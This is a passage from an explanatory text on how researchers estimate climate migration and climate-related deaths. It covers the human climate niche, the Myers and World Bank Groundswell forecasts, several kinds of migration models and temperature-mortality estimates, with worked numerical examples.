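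2. Plot average density against temperature. The densest settlement is at about 11°C to 15°C, with a smaller peak in warmer places, mostly in the Indian monsoon region.
3. Fit a smooth curve with two humps. This curve is the niche. Xu and colleagues found much the same pattern in reconstructions of where people lived 500 and 6,000 years ago.
4. Lay the curve over a map of the future climate to see where people would live if they kept the same distribution across temperatures, and compare this with the old map.

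The last step gives the headline figure. If rᵢ is the share of humanity that the curve places in square i under the old climate, and qᵢ the share under the new one, then the share of people outside the niche is

E = ½ Σ |qᵢ − rᵢ|.

The sum of the differences is halved because every loss in one square is a gain in another. Suppose the world has three regions, with 50%, 30% and 20% of its people, and that after some warming the shares that fit the curve are 43%, 28% and 29%. The first region has 7 percentage points too many and the second has 2, so 9% of humanity is outside the niche. These people have not moved and do not necessarily want to.

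Lenton and colleagues used the population of 1980 and the climate of 1960–1990 as their baseline. They found that by 2000–2020, warming had put 9% of people outside the niche. Multiplied by the 2010 population of 6.9 billion, this gives 624 million, the source of the claim that climate change has already pushed more than 600 million people out. Two further measures give quite different results. One counts people who live at a mean annual temperature of 29°C or more, of whom there were only 12 million at the baseline. The other adds the effect of population growth in hot places.

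| Measure | 2000–2020 climate | 1.5°C of warming | 2.7°C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean temperature of 29°C or more | 62 million (0.9%) | 0.4 billion (5%) | 2.1 billion (22%) |
| Outside the niche, warming only | 624 million (9%) | 1.3 billion (14%) | 2.8 billion (29%) |
| Outside the niche, warming and population change | About 700 million (10%) | 2.7 billion (28%) | 3.7 billion (39%) |

The last two columns assume a world population of 9.5 billion. "A third of humanity" at 2.7°C is shorthand for a range of 22% to 39%, and Lenton and colleagues describe the 39% as an upper estimate.

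About ten times as many people are "outside the niche" today as live in extreme heat. Those outside the niche but not in extreme heat live in places that have warmed to a temperature at which people have historically been less concentrated. A town that warms from 14°C to 16°C adds to the total, although many people would call its new climate pleasant. The curve also dips between 19°C and 24°C, because much of the land at those temperatures is dry, so by this method a city that warms from 23°C to 26°C moves deeper into the niche.

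Xu and colleagues calculated that about 3.5 billion people would have to move by 2070 for humanity to keep its past distribution across temperatures, assuming very high emissions and fast population growth. With strong cuts in emissions, the number was 1.5 billion. They state that this is not a prediction of migration, and they expect far fewer people to move, because people avoid moving when they can and often have ways to adapt. Newspaper reports that describe these billions as future refugees leave out this qualification.

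### Should anyone worry about leaving the niche?

There are decent reasons to take the niche seriously. People have stayed concentrated at similar temperatures for thousands of years despite great changes in technology, which suggests that temperature matters. Crops and livestock have a similar distribution, and about half the world's people depend on small farms where much of the work is physical. Xu and colleagues also cite a separate study of 166 countries, which compared each country's economic output in warmer and cooler years and found that output was highest at about 13°C.

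The 29°C line also corresponds to frequent extreme heat. According to Lenton and colleagues, places at that average have more than 75 days a year above 40°C and more than ten with a wet-bulb temperature above 28°C.

The main objection is that temperate regions may be crowded for historical reasons, because farming and industry happened to take off there, and that people could live just as well elsewhere. Klinger and Ryan (2022), in *Population distribution within the human climate niche*, looked at total population as well as density and found that more people live at mean temperatures of 20°C to 30°C than at 10°C to 20°C. Most people in places with over 1,000 inhabitants per square kilometre also live in the warmer band. The ratio between the two bands' densities has changed considerably over time, which weakens the argument based on the pattern's stability. But density drops sharply between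 26–28°C and 28–30°C, and Klinger and Ryan accept that this fits a real barrier above 30°C.

Tol (2024), in *The climate niche of Homo Sapiens*, criticises how Xu and colleagues drew the boundary of liveable climates. According to Tol, they assumed that the outer 10% of the population already lives in unsuitable climates, which would make a rich and thriving city like Singapore unliveable. Tol instead counts a climate as liveable if anyone lives in it permanently. On this definition, a further 1°C of warming would make hardly any difference, and an earlier version of the paper (Tol 2023) estimated that a further 2°C would put some 200 million people in unprecedented heat.

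Tol's test is probably too lenient, because a few thousand herders living in a very hot desert don't show that a population as large as northern India's could live in the same heat. Yet even this test leaves hundreds of millions of people in heat that nobody has lived with before.

Hot cities are the clearest evidence that the niche is not a limit on where people will choose to live. Dubai has a mean annual temperature of about 28°C, and its population has more than quadrupled since 2000. Across 13,115 urban settlements, exposure to dangerous heat tripled between 1983 and 2016, and *The world's largest cities under climate change and their adaptive capacity* attributes this largely to population growth. People moved to hot cities for work, or were born there and stayed. But air conditioning makes the heat much easier to live with in Dubai than in a poor district of Karachi, and it doesn't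 help a farmer in a field.

The meaning of a niche is unclear for a species that keeps changing its surroundings. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) points out that one could define the basic human niche by the conditions of Africa 200,000 to 300,000 years ago or by everywhere people live today, which would arguably include Antarctic research stations. The temperature curve is better understood as a description of where farming societies have been densest than as a biological limit.

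### From exposed people to migrants in Pakistan

Estimating migration from heat exposure requires a measurement of how migration responds to heat. Pakistan is a useful example because it has both an exposure estimate and a measured response. Lenton and colleagues estimate that, at 2.7°C of warming, more than 80 million people there would live at mean temperatures of 29°C or more. This is an estimate of exposure, so it can't be used as a count of migrants.

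The survey covered rural people aged 15 to 39, so suppose that 60% of the 80 million are rural and that 40% of those are in this age group. That makes 19.2 million people, or 9.6 million of each sex. In a hot, dry year, an extra 11% of the men and 3% of the women leave:

(9.6 million × 0.11) + (9.6 million × 0.03) ≈ 1.3 million.

This is 1.7% of the exposed population. If every year for a decade were hot and dry, 72% of the men would have left by the end instead of 10%, and 40% of the women instead of 18%. The difference is about 8 million people, a tenth of the headline number. If each of them took one child or older relative along, the total would be 16 million.

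Even the 8 million is probably too high for a decade. It assumes that people respond to the tenth hot year as strongly as to the first, and that the towns still have work for new arrivals. It also doesn't account for the difference between a hot wheat season and a high annual average. But it leaves out city dwellers and anyone who turns 15 during the decade. People could also respond more strongly to heat more extreme than any in the survey. Most of those who left would presumably stay in Pakistan.

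The same tenth of the 2.1 billion people exposed worldwide would be about 210 million, but data from 583 Pakistani households can't be used to predict how Nigerians or Indonesians will respond. Niger has the seventh-largest exposed population in the projections and is one of the countries where Peri and Sasahara expect warming to keep people in the countryside.

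## Projecting climate migration to 2050 and 2100

Forecasts of climate migration run from tens of millions of people to more than a billion, often for the same year, 2050. Forecasters disagree about how people will respond to a changing climate, and they also count different groups. Some count everyone who lives in a country at risk, some count only people who resettle within their own country, and some count only those who cross a border.

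### Norman Myers's 200 million

The best-known forecast came from Norman Myers, an environmental scientist at Oxford. In 1993 he added up regional estimates to predict 150 million environmental refugees by 2050. China and India accounted for 30 million each, Bangladesh for 15 million, Egypt for 14 million, other deltas and coasts for 10 million, and small island states for 1 million. The other 50 million would come from regions where climate change disrupted farming. Myers later raised the total to 200 million.

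Myers estimated how many people would live on coastal land that a higher sea might flood. According to BBC Radio 4's *More or Less* (2013), a programme about statistics, Myers then assumed that everyone affected by a sea-level rise of about 50 cm would have to migrate. Robert McLeman, a migration researcher, told the magazine *Geographical* that Myers often made these projections "on the back of an envelope", but added that this was perhaps a slight exaggeration.

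Myers's method does not account for dikes, raised houses or people who decide to stay. Suppose that 8 million people live on low land in a delta and that the population will grow by half by 2050. The method would count all 12 million as refugees. If dikes protected three-quarters of them and half of the rest moved, there would be 1.5 million refugees.

Myers defended the estimate to the BBC but accepted that it was very difficult to say how many environmental refugees there were or where they were. The original wording was more careful than most quotations of it. In 2002 Myers wrote that "there could be as many as 200 million people overtaken by" rising seas, disrupted rains and drought once global warming took hold. This sentence gives no date, and people overtaken by a drought do not necessarily leave because of it.

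### Forecasts that have come due

Myers also counted at least 25 million environmental refugees in 1995 and thought the number could well double by 2010. The International Migration Institute's *Climate refugees* recounts that UNEP warned of 50 million in 2005 and published a map of the regions at risk.

In 2011 a journalist pointed out that censuses showed populations growing in several places on the map, including the Bahamas and the Solomon Islands. Carbon Brief's *Missing migrants* reports that UNEP removed the map from its website, which drew more attention to the story. Population growth is weak evidence against the forecast, because births can make an island's population grow even while many people leave. But nobody had evidence that the 50 million existed. By then, a speaker at an American scientific meeting was forecasting the same number for 2020.

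Myers's figure of 50 million environmental refugees in 2010 was probably far too high, although the true number is unknown because nobody counted them. IDMC estimated that disasters caused about 42 million movements that year, but most were people fleeing floods in China and Pakistan, whereas Myers meant people who had left more or less permanently, with little hope of return. Even at the end of 2025, IDMC counted only 13.6 million people still displaced by disasters of any kind, though its count misses most people who leave because of drought.

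UN officials working on desertification repeated an estimate that about 60 million people would leave degraded land in sub-Saharan Africa for North Africa and Europe by 2020. The Pew Research Center found that about 4 million migrants from sub-Saharan Africa were living in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland in 2017, whatever their reason for coming.

### Where the billions come from

The forecasts above a billion mostly count people who are not climate migrants. In *Human Tide* (2007), the British charity Christian Aid predicted that a billion people would be displaced by 2050, 645 million of them by dams, mines and other development projects and 250 million by climate change.

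The more recent figure of 1.2 billion comes from the *Ecological Threat Register* (2020) by the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank. The institute rated countries on threats such as water stress, food insecurity, floods, rising temperatures and rapid population growth. It then added up the populations of the 31 countries it judged too fragile to withstand the threats they would face by 2050. Pakistan contributed the most people, followed by Ethiopia and Iran.

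So the 1.2 billion includes every resident of these countries, whatever their individual risk. The institute described them as at risk of displacement, but many news reports said they were forecast to move. If 3% of them moved, close to the share in the World Bank's most pessimistic projection, there would be 36 million migrants. The estimates of billions of people outside the human climate niche have the same weakness, because they also count everyone exposed, whether or not they would move.

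### How the World Bank's projection works

The World Bank's *Groundswell* reports contain the most influential modern forecast. The first report (Kumari Rigaud, de Sherbinin and colleagues, 2018) projected up to 143 million internal climate migrants by 2050 in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America. *Groundswell Part II* (Clement, Kumari Rigaud and colleagues, 2021) added three more regions and raised the total to 216 million, almost 3% of the projected population.

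Both reports use a gravity model. In its simplest form, such a model predicts that migration between two places increases with their populations and decreases with the distance between them, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. The World Bank's version doesn't calculate journeys between places. It divides each country into squares about 14 km across and gives every square a score for how strongly it attracts people:

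vᵢ = Aᵢ lᵢ Σⱼ Pⱼᵅ exp(−β dᵢⱼ).

The sum measures how close square i is to other people. Pⱼ is the population of square j, and dᵢⱼ is its distance from square i. The parameter α sets how much extra pull a large population has, and β sets how quickly that pull fades with distance. Crowded areas score highly because they usually have more jobs, roads and services, and the model uses population as a proxy for these because comparable data on them are hard to find. The factor lᵢ excludes land where people can't settle, such as steep slopes and nature reserves. Climate change enters mainly through Aᵢ, which raises or lowers a square's appeal according to local conditions.

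The projection then goes as follows:

1. Simulate water and crops. The researchers took projections of river flow and of maize, wheat, rice and soybean yields, and compared each decade with the average for 1970–2010. The index is (D − B) ÷ B, where D is the decade's average and B the baseline, so −0.6 means 60% less water or food than normal.
2. Estimate how people respond. They fitted α and β to changes in population in 1990–2000 and 2000–2010, then tested whether water and crops explained the remaining errors. Water had the strongest influence, in towns as well as in the countryside. Crops came second, and the researchers used them only for rural areas.
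3. Remove the coast. They made low-lying coastal land unavailable for settlement.
4. Distribute the population. For each decade to 2050, they took a country's projected population change and shared it out among the squares in proportion to their scores.
5. Do it again without climate change, and subtract the second map from the first. They counted squares with more people as having gained climate migrants, and squares with fewer as having lost them.

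In a made-up example, a country with two districts will grow by a million people. Without climate change, the hill district scores 60 and the plain 40, so they gain 600,000 and 400,000 people. If the rivers in the hills shrink and Aᵢ there falls by a fifth, the hill district's score drops to 48. It then gains 48/88 of the million, or about 545,000, and the plain gains the other 455,000. The model counts the hill district's loss of about 55,000 people, compared with the scenario without climate change, as climate migrants.

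Clement and colleagues infer migration in this example from the difference between the maps, assuming that birth and death rates are about the same in both. The 55,000 could be people who leave the hills, or people from the plain who would have moved to the hills but now stay. Clement and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in rare cases where better growing conditions keep people in the countryside who would otherwise have left. The method counts these people as arrivals.

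### What "up to 216 million" means

The World Bank team ran three scenarios. The pessimistic one combines very high emissions with unequal development, in which poor countries have fast population growth and little schooling. The second has the same emissions but more inclusive development, and the third has the same unequal development but much lower emissions. The team ran each scenario four times, using different combinations of climate, water and crop models.

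The 216 million is the high end of the pessimistic scenario, not its average. It breaks down as follows.

| Region | Climate migrants by 2050, high end | Share of projected population |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 85.7 million | 4.2% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 48.4 million | 2.5% |
| South Asia | 40.5 million | 1.8% |
| North Africa | 19.3 million | 9.0% |
| Latin America | 17.1 million | 2.6% |
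| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | 5.1 million | 2.3% |

North Africa has the largest share, mostly because water is severely scarce and the sea threatens the Nile Delta. Bangladesh accounts for up to 19.9 million climate migrants, almost half of South Asia's total.

The World Bank also says that early action could cut the total by up to 80%, to 44 million. The 80% figure compares the high end of the worst scenario with the low end of the low-emissions scenario, which State of the Planet (2021), a Columbia University news site, gives as 48 million rather than 44 million. Much of the gap therefore comes from differences between models, which no policy can change. For Central Asia, Clement and colleagues give an average of 2.4 million climate migrants in the pessimistic scenario and 1.7 million in the low-emissions scenario, a reduction of 29%.

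A total of 216 million people over the 30 years from 2020 to 2050 averages 7.2 million a year, or about one in a thousand of the population covered. The model starts from the 2010 population, and over the 40 years from 2010 to 2050 the average is 5.4 million a year. The pace also varies over time, and in Central Asia it speeds up after 2030 in the pessimistic scenario.

It would be natural to add the 7.2 million to the 27.2 million movements that weather-related disasters caused in 2025, but the sum would be meaningless:

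- The disaster figure counts every flight from home, including repeats and evacuations that last a night. The World Bank figure counts lasting shifts in where people live.
- The disaster figure includes movements that would have happened without any warming. The World Bank figure is only the difference that climate change makes.
- They can overlap. If floods ruin a family's farm three years running and the family settles in a city, the floods add to the movements, and the lost harvests can also add to the projected migrants.

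The World Bank's figure of 216 million is also easy to confuse with Myers's. *This Warming Planet Should Learn How to Talk About Migration* (Martin Rodriguez, 2026) opens by stating that climate change could displace more than 200 million people by 2050, which roughly matches both forecasts. But Myers mainly counted people on threatened land, while the World Bank counted changes in settlement, so their agreement is a coincidence and doesn't make either forecast more credible.

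### What the World Bank left out

Clement and colleagues call their estimate conservative because of what it leaves out. It covers 106 countries and excludes most rich ones, the Middle East, small island states, Russia and Ukraine. The model omits climate-driven migration across borders, seasonal migration, famines and wars. It counts storms and floods only if they change water or crops over several years. It includes heat only through its effects on crops and water, so it can't capture a builder who leaves a city because the summers have become unbearable.

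Excluding the Middle East matters most for the claim about water shortage, since many of the driest countries are there. The researchers left the region out because they had no reliable starting population for it, as war had displaced so many people in Syria and Yemen.

However, other choices probably make the estimate too high. The water and crop simulations keep technology and farm management fixed after 2005, so farmers never change crop varieties or improve their irrigation. The high-emissions scenario leads to 3°C to 5.5°C of further warming by 2100, far more than current policies imply, though the gap is smaller in 2050. Clement and colleagues also note that some researchers now doubt whether such high emissions are compatible with the development paths used for the estimate.

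The most questionable choice is to treat all coastal land below 2 metres as uninhabitable. In the high-emissions scenario, the sea rises by 19 to 32 cm by 2050, and the team added well over a metre and a half for storm surges. They chose 2 metres partly because a smaller rise would barely have shown on a map of 14 km squares. But millions of people already live on land that a surge could reach, some behind dikes and others with occasional floods.

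### Rising seas, with and without defences

Forecasts of how many people rising seas will displace depend heavily on whether countries defend their coasts. In a 2011 study, Nicholls and colleagues estimated that 2 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 could displace up to 187 million people if no coasts were defended. They thought countries could avoid most of this displacement by building and raising defences widely. Two metres is about twice the upper end of the IPCC's likely range for 2100, even with very high emissions.

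In *Coastal Migration Due to 21st Century Sea-Level Rise* (2021), Daniel Lincke and Jochen Hinkel compared the cost of protecting each stretch of coast with the cost of abandoning the land and moving its inhabitants. Assuming that coasts would be defended only where protection cost less, they projected that 17 million to 72 million people would migrate over the century, depending on emissions and development.

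The number is fairly low because most coastal residents live along the small part of the coast that is worth protecting. In a 2018 study, Lincke and Hinkel found that protection made economic sense for about 13% of the world's coastline, which held about 90% of the people on coastal flood plains.

Governments may not build every dike that would pay for itself. A poor country can lack the money or fail to maintain what it builds, and defences can fail in a storm. The range of 17 million to 72 million is therefore better read as what could happen with sensible investment than as a forecast. It still seems more reliable than most other numbers for 2100, because land height and sea level rise are much easier to estimate than how a drought will affect a family's plans.

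### Extending the effects of past weather

An econometric projection starts with a measured effect, such as the increase in migration after a dry decade, and applies it to a future climate. The estimate for heat in Pakistan in the previous section was a simple example. Schewe and Beyer (2025), in *The magnitude of climate change-induced migration*, write the typical model as

m = b Cᵅ, or log m = log b + α log C.

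Here m is the number of migrants, C is a climate variable such as temperature, α measures how strongly migration responds to C, and b represents everything else that affects migration. (This α is unrelated to the one in the gravity model.) If α is 0.5 and C doubles, migration increases by about 41%.

The weakness is that b includes wages, borders and family ties abroad, and the researcher has to assume that α stays the same however much these change. Income is an obvious problem, since drought and heat tend to increase migration in middle-income countries but not in the poorest. Schewe and Beyer note that world output grows three- to eightfold by 2100 in economic scenarios. People who are too poor to leave their country today may be able to afford it in 2060, so even the sign of that country's α could change.

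Migration also changes later migration. When people leave, fewer potential migrants remain, but those who have left can lend relatives the fare and find them a job. A regression on yearly weather leaves out both effects, and over several decades either could become large.

Projections vary widely. Cattaneo, Massetti and colleagues (2024) projected about 100 to 200 million additional moves across borders worldwide by around 2050, excluding moves by people from rich countries. Cottier (2024) projected 0.1 to 1.2 million additional migrants between African countries. Marchiori, Maystadt and Schumacher (2012) projected that by the end of the century, weather anomalies would cause 3 to 25 million more people to leave sub-Saharan African countries every year.

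### When climate change makes people too poor to leave

Economic equilibrium models start from the choice itself. Each person compares the places they could live, and the share of people who go from i to j is

pᵢⱼ = exp(uⱼ − cᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(uₖ − cᵢₖ),

where uⱼ is how good life is in place j, mostly because of wages, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving there, which is zero for staying. The model then recalculates wages to reflect the new arrivals, and repeats the process until wages and migration are consistent with each other.

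If u is 0 in a village and 2 in a city, and the moving cost is 3, about 27% of the villagers leave. If drought cuts the village's u to −0.5, the share rises to 38%. But the newcomers push down city wages, and if this lowers the city's u to 1.8, only 33% leave. An econometric projection would normally miss this wage effect.

Suppose the drought also uses up the savings that would have paid for the journey, which raises the effective cost to 3.8. With the city's u still at 2, the share who leave falls to 21%, below the original 27%.

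*Climate Change, Inequality, and Human Migration* (Burzyński, Deuster and colleagues, 2022) applies this type of model to the whole world. Its median projection is that climate change will make 62 million working-age people relocate permanently over the 21st century. Few of those harmed by climate change manage to move abroad, because of the cost and immigration laws. Burzyński and colleagues conclude that massive international flows are unlikely unless extreme climate change coincides with very open borders. Their projections for internal migration in Africa by about 2050 range from 7 million fewer moves to 2 million more.

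Benveniste, Oppenheimer and Fleurbaey (2022) examined the poverty effect in *Climate change increases resource-constrained international immobility*. They added migration and the distribution of income within each region to an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, emissions and climate damage. In a scenario with medium warming and development, climate change reduces emigration among people with the lowest incomes by more than 10% in 2100. In the most pessimistic scenarios, with catastrophic damage, the reduction reaches 35%.

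These percentages apply to international migration by the poorest people, so they don't mean that total migration would fall by a third. A low forecast can be bad news, because when climate change does more damage in the model, fewer poor people emigrate and more people are stuck in places that are getting worse.

Climate change may already have slightly reduced international migration from African countries. Rikani, Otto and colleagues (2023) estimated that it reduced the number of moves by 20,000 to 40,000 between 1990 and 2020 by slowing economic growth. They considered only this effect, so migration driven directly by drought could have outweighed it.

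### Simulated people and real droughts

An agent-based model simulates individuals who follow rules. In a model of farmers, for example, each farmer's harvest in a simulated year depends on the rainfall. A farmer whose income has fallen below some level might ask relatives about work elsewhere, and leave if enough of them have already gone. Researchers run the model for thousands of farmers over many simulated years, then count those who have moved.

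The method can reproduce behaviour that an average hides, such as a village emptying quickly once a few families have left. In a model of Burkina Faso by Kniveton, Smith and Wood (2011), described by Clement and colleagues, people discuss the changing rainfall within their social networks before deciding whether to migrate. A gradual decline in rain led to the most migration when society and government were also changing. *Livelihood, education goals affect migration under climate change* (Stefanacci, 2026) reports that giving people in a model of Senegal aspirations for work and education significantly changed where they went, since someone who hopes to earn a degree may pay more now for a better income later.

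Smirnov and colleagues applied the approach to drought worldwide in a 2022 study. In their model, people leave when drought makes home unacceptable and look for somewhere good enough, not necessarily the best place available. The study projects that drought-related migration will roughly triple by the end of the century even with substantial cuts in emissions, and could rise by about 500% if emissions continue unchecked. These increases apply only to the migration that the model attributes to drought, a small part of all migration.

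For Africa, the very high emissions scenario adds more than 5 million international and 4 million internal moves compared with the moderate one, counting only the 20 largest flows. These totals use the lowest value Schewe and Beyer considered for the maximum probability that a person migrates. They report that the highest value makes the results three to five times as large. Since nobody has measured this probability worldwide, the percentage increases deserve more attention than the totals.

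### Can any of the models reproduce the past?

Schewe and Beyer compared seven models for Africa around 2050, under medium-high or high emissions. The table gives the total additional moves due to climate change over the whole period, in millions. Schewe and Beyer converted some of the figures themselves, and those for Smirnov and colleagues are for the end of the century.

| Model | Method | Across borders | Within countries |
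|---|---|---|---|
| *Groundswell* and a later African version | Gravity | Not covered | +50 to +110 |
| Burzyński and colleagues | Economic equilibrium | +3 to +9 | −7 to +2 |
| Smirnov and colleagues | Agent-based | More than +5 | More than +4 |
| Rikani and colleagues (2022) | Effect of heat on national income | +0.02 to +0.4 | Not covered |
| Cottier | Econometric | +0.2 to +1.9 | Not covered |
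| Cattaneo, Massetti and colleagues | Econometric | +15 to +30 | Not covered |
| Marchiori and colleagues | Econometric | +30 to +280 | Covered, but no comparable figure |

Even without the highest and lowest results, projections of migration across borders differ by a factor of about a hundred. For migration within countries, the models differ on whether climate change increases it. The projections diverge more than the early forecasts, including Myers's, that Gemenne (2011) reviewed in *Why the numbers don't add up*. Better methods have made the assumptions explicit but have not narrowed the range of results.

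The comparison also casts doubt on the common belief that climate migration will stay mostly within countries. Only three of the studies cover both internal and cross-border moves. Marchiori and colleagues project more internal moves, Burzyński and colleagues project more cross-border moves, and Smirnov and colleagues project similar numbers of each. These are projections, so they don't contradict the evidence that most climate-related movement is internal now.

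A good way to choose between models would be to start each one in, say, 1990 and compare its predictions with the migration that followed. Schewe and Beyer found such comparisons with past trends for only two of the seven, those by Rikani and colleagues and by Cottier, and both models failed. Schewe also helped to build *Groundswell*, so the criticism is harder to dismiss as an outsider's.

In a more limited test, the World Bank team fitted the model to half of the squares in Mexico and in Ethiopia for 2000–2010 and used it to predict the population of the other half. Without climate, the average error was 12.8% in Mexico and 17.3% in Ethiopia. Adding water and crops to the model reduced the errors to 11.3% and 15.4%. This suggests that water and crops help somewhat in predicting where people live, but the test covered only the decade used to fit the model, so it doesn't show whether the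 model can predict later migration.

The remaining errors are several times larger than the model's estimate of climate migration, which is 3% of the population. Many of these errors appear in both maps and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, so they don't invalidate the estimate. But any error in the estimated effect of water or crops does affect the result. Only a few countries had good data for estimating that effect, so the model applies Botswana's estimate to all of southern Africa and the Kyrgyz Republic's to all of Central Asia.

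Projections for 2050 depend on understanding how migration changes over time. The econometric models explain these changes poorly, though they are good at explaining why one country has more emigrants than another. A model could correctly predict that far more people move to the United States from Mexico than from Uruguay, and still miss the sharp fall in Mexican migration after 2007.

Schewe and Beyer suggest that researchers first estimate how much migration climate change has already caused. So far this has hardly been easier than projecting future migration. Rikani and colleagues found that climate change had slightly reduced migration, while Marchiori and colleagues attributed to it about 5 million international moves and 170 million moves from the countryside to cities in sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 2000.

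### Which model for which question

*Bridging the Gap Between Climate Mobility Modeling and Policy Action* (Ober, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 models for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Eleven cover only Bangladesh or the United States, and 17 cover only internal migration. About a quarter treat sea-level rise as the main or only hazard, so the research on water shortage, famine and heat is thinner than the number of models suggests.

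The review also included consultations with 19 people from governments, donors, city planning and civil society. They were most familiar with projections from the World Bank, the news organisation ProPublica and First Street, a climate-risk firm, and least familiar with academic projections. Ober and colleagues argue that three decades of asking how many people will move have distracted from whether the estimates help anyone make decisions.

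A gravity model is most useful for identifying districts that may gain or lose people by 2050, which a government can then check with local data. According to the National Academies' *Climate Change and Human Migration* (2024), Alex de Sherbinin, one of the *Groundswell* modellers, has cautioned that such models can identify hotspots but are often too deterministic. The map of where people might go is probably more informative than the total of 216 million.

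Econometric models suit the narrower question of how much another dry decade would change migration if incomes and borders stayed much as they are now. They can project migration ten or twenty years ahead. An equilibrium model is better for estimating the effect of tighter borders or falling wages, because it accounts for how people and wages respond, though the direction of the change it predicts is more believable than the size. An agent-based model is best for testing a local policy, such as crop insurance in one district, if there are good household surveys. Ober and colleagues point out that the models that represent individual decisions most convincingly are also the hardest to apply to another place.

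Nearly all of the 37 models make projections to 2050 or later, but a model's end date is a poor guide to how far ahead it is reliable. *Groundswell* stops at 2050 and predicts that the climate's influence will be much stronger after that. The models that run to 2100 depend on assumptions about how rich people will be, which borders will be open and whether people will respond to unprecedented heat as they did to ordinary hot years. Past 2050 they are useful mainly for comparing scenarios, such as high and low emissions with the same borders open.

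The coastal models have a stronger basis for projecting to 2100, and the sea will keep rising for centuries afterwards. But none of the forecasts described here includes a probability for extreme migration, such as a billion people moving. The range of published estimates can't be used to infer that probability, because it mostly reflects differences in methods and in what was counted.

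## Estimating climate deaths and comparing them with displacement

Researchers estimate climate deaths statistically, as they do climate migration, because death certificates don't list climate change as a cause. Most people who die in a heatwave die of heart or lung disease, and a doctor can't tell which of them would have survived in a cooler world. The data on deaths are better than the data on migration, because many countries record the date and place of nearly every death, while few record moves nearly as carefully.

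### How researchers get from temperature to deaths

The usual starting point is a curve relating temperature to mortality. Researchers compare the number of deaths in the same place on cold, mild and hot days, after allowing for the season and long-run trends. The curve is usually U-shaped, with the fewest deaths at some comfortable temperature in between. They then apply it twice, once to the actual temperatures and once to the temperatures a climate model gives for a world without warming. In simplified form, the number of deaths due to warming is

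X = Σ D [r(Tₜ) − r(T⁰ₜ)],

where D is the number of deaths on a day at the safest temperature, r(T) is the proportional increase in deaths at temperature T, Tₜ is the actual temperature on day t, and T⁰ₜ is what it would have been without warming.

Suppose that 100 people die in a city on a mild day, 110 on a very hot day and 105 on a cold day. Warming turns ten mild days a year into very hot ones, and twelve cold days into mild ones. That adds 100 heat deaths and prevents 60 cold deaths, a net increase of 40. If people buy air conditioners and only 104 die on each very hot day, there are 40 extra heat deaths and warming saves 20 lives overall. A study that counted only heat deaths and ignored adaptation would report 100 extra deaths.

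Warming could prevent many deaths from cold, which would offset some deaths from heat. Zhao, Guo and colleagues estimated in 2021 that cold contributed to about 4.6 million deaths a year in 2000–2019 and heat to about 490,000. These estimates don't mean that warming will save lives overall, because most of the deaths attributed to cold happen on cool days rather than freezing ones, and some of the winter excess comes from infections that would spread anyway. The reduction in cold deaths would also mainly benefit cold countries, many of them rich, while the extra heat deaths are concentrated in hot, poor ones.

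The data can also overstate how much heat shortens lives, because some people who die on a hot day would have died within weeks anyway. Studies that use yearly death rates largely avoid this problem, since a death that comes three weeks early usually still falls in the same year.

### The 250,000 deaths a year

The most quoted estimate, 250,000 deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, comes from the World Health Organization's *Quantitative risk assessment of the effects of climate change on selected causes of death* (2014). The report compares a future with medium-high emissions to one with the same population and economy but the climate of 1961–1990. For 2030, it projects 95,000 additional deaths from childhood undernutrition, 60,000 from malaria, 48,000 from diarrhoea and 38,000 from heat among the elderly. For 2050, it projects fewer deaths from undernutrition and diarrhoea because child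 health improves, but more than 100,000 from heat.

The estimate leaves out water scarcity, river floods, major heatwaves, economic damage, migration and conflict because the models could not handle them. Water shortage, one of the three causes in the claim about mass migration, is therefore included only through its effect on crops. The estimate also counts heat deaths without subtracting any reduction in cold deaths.

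People often cite WHO's estimate of 250,000 deaths as if it were a count of current deaths or a total for all causes. The UN's *Health FastFacts* (2025) still used the estimate more than a decade after WHO published it. WHO's fact sheet *Climate change* (2023) calls it conservative and notes that drought and migration pressures remain hard to model.

Newer estimates of heat deaths are much higher. The Lancet Countdown's *2026 Report* (2026), an annual review of climate and health, calls for climate change to be declared a global health emergency. *1.1.5 Heat-related mortality* (Killick, 2026) gives the same project's estimate of a record 710,000 heat deaths in 2023, 71.5% of them due to climate change. That is about 508,000 deaths, 13 times WHO's projection for 2030.

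The two numbers differ so much partly because they measure different things. The older estimate covers only elderly people, includes some adaptation and uses 1961–1990 as its baseline, when the climate had already warmed a little. The newer one compares a record-hot year with a climate without any human-caused warming, and is based on the assumption that the temperature curve stays the same over time. Killick acknowledges that this assumption could make the estimate too high. The newer estimate also covers only heat, so it doesn't measure the net effect of warming on deaths.

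The share of heat deaths attributed to climate change has also risen. WHO's 2023 fact sheet put it at 37%, a figure from a study of 43 countries covering years up to 2018. A hotter year and wider coverage could explain much of the increase.

### Allowing for adaptation

Carleton and co-authors (2022), in *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change*, tried to measure adaptation instead of assuming it. They used death records from 40 countries to estimate how temperature affects death rates in different age groups, and let the effect vary with a region's income and usual climate. A day at 35°C kills more people in Seattle than in Houston, where nearly everyone has air conditioning. The researchers used differences like this to predict how Seattle would respond if its climate became more like Houston's. They also estimated the cost of adaptation, since a household that buys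 an air conditioner has less money for other things.

With very high emissions and no adaptation, they projected 221 additional deaths per 100,000 people a year by 2100. Rising incomes reduced this to 104, and adaptation to the new climate reduced it further to 73. Adding the cost of adapting, converted into an equivalent number of deaths, raised it to 85. With moderate emissions, much closer to what current policies imply, the final figure was about 14.

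The effects vary greatly around the average. With very high emissions, the harm in Accra, the capital of Ghana, was equivalent to about 160 additional deaths per 100,000 people a year. In Oslo, warming prevented the equivalent of about 230 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

These projections are better evidence than a fixed curve, but they depend on poor countries becoming rich enough to adapt. The researchers also had to predict the response of most countries, including nearly all of Africa, from data collected elsewhere.

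### Deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, asked how many deaths one more tonne of emissions would cause. The calculation for a tonne emitted in 2020 is

MCC = Σ δ′(Tₜ) × (∂Tₜ/∂E) × Lₜdₜ,

where the sum covers the years from 2020 to 2100. Here δ(T) is the percentage increase in the world's death rate at warming T, and δ′(T) is how steeply it rises. The second term is how much the extra tonne warms the planet in year t, and Lₜdₜ is the number of people who would have died that year anyway.

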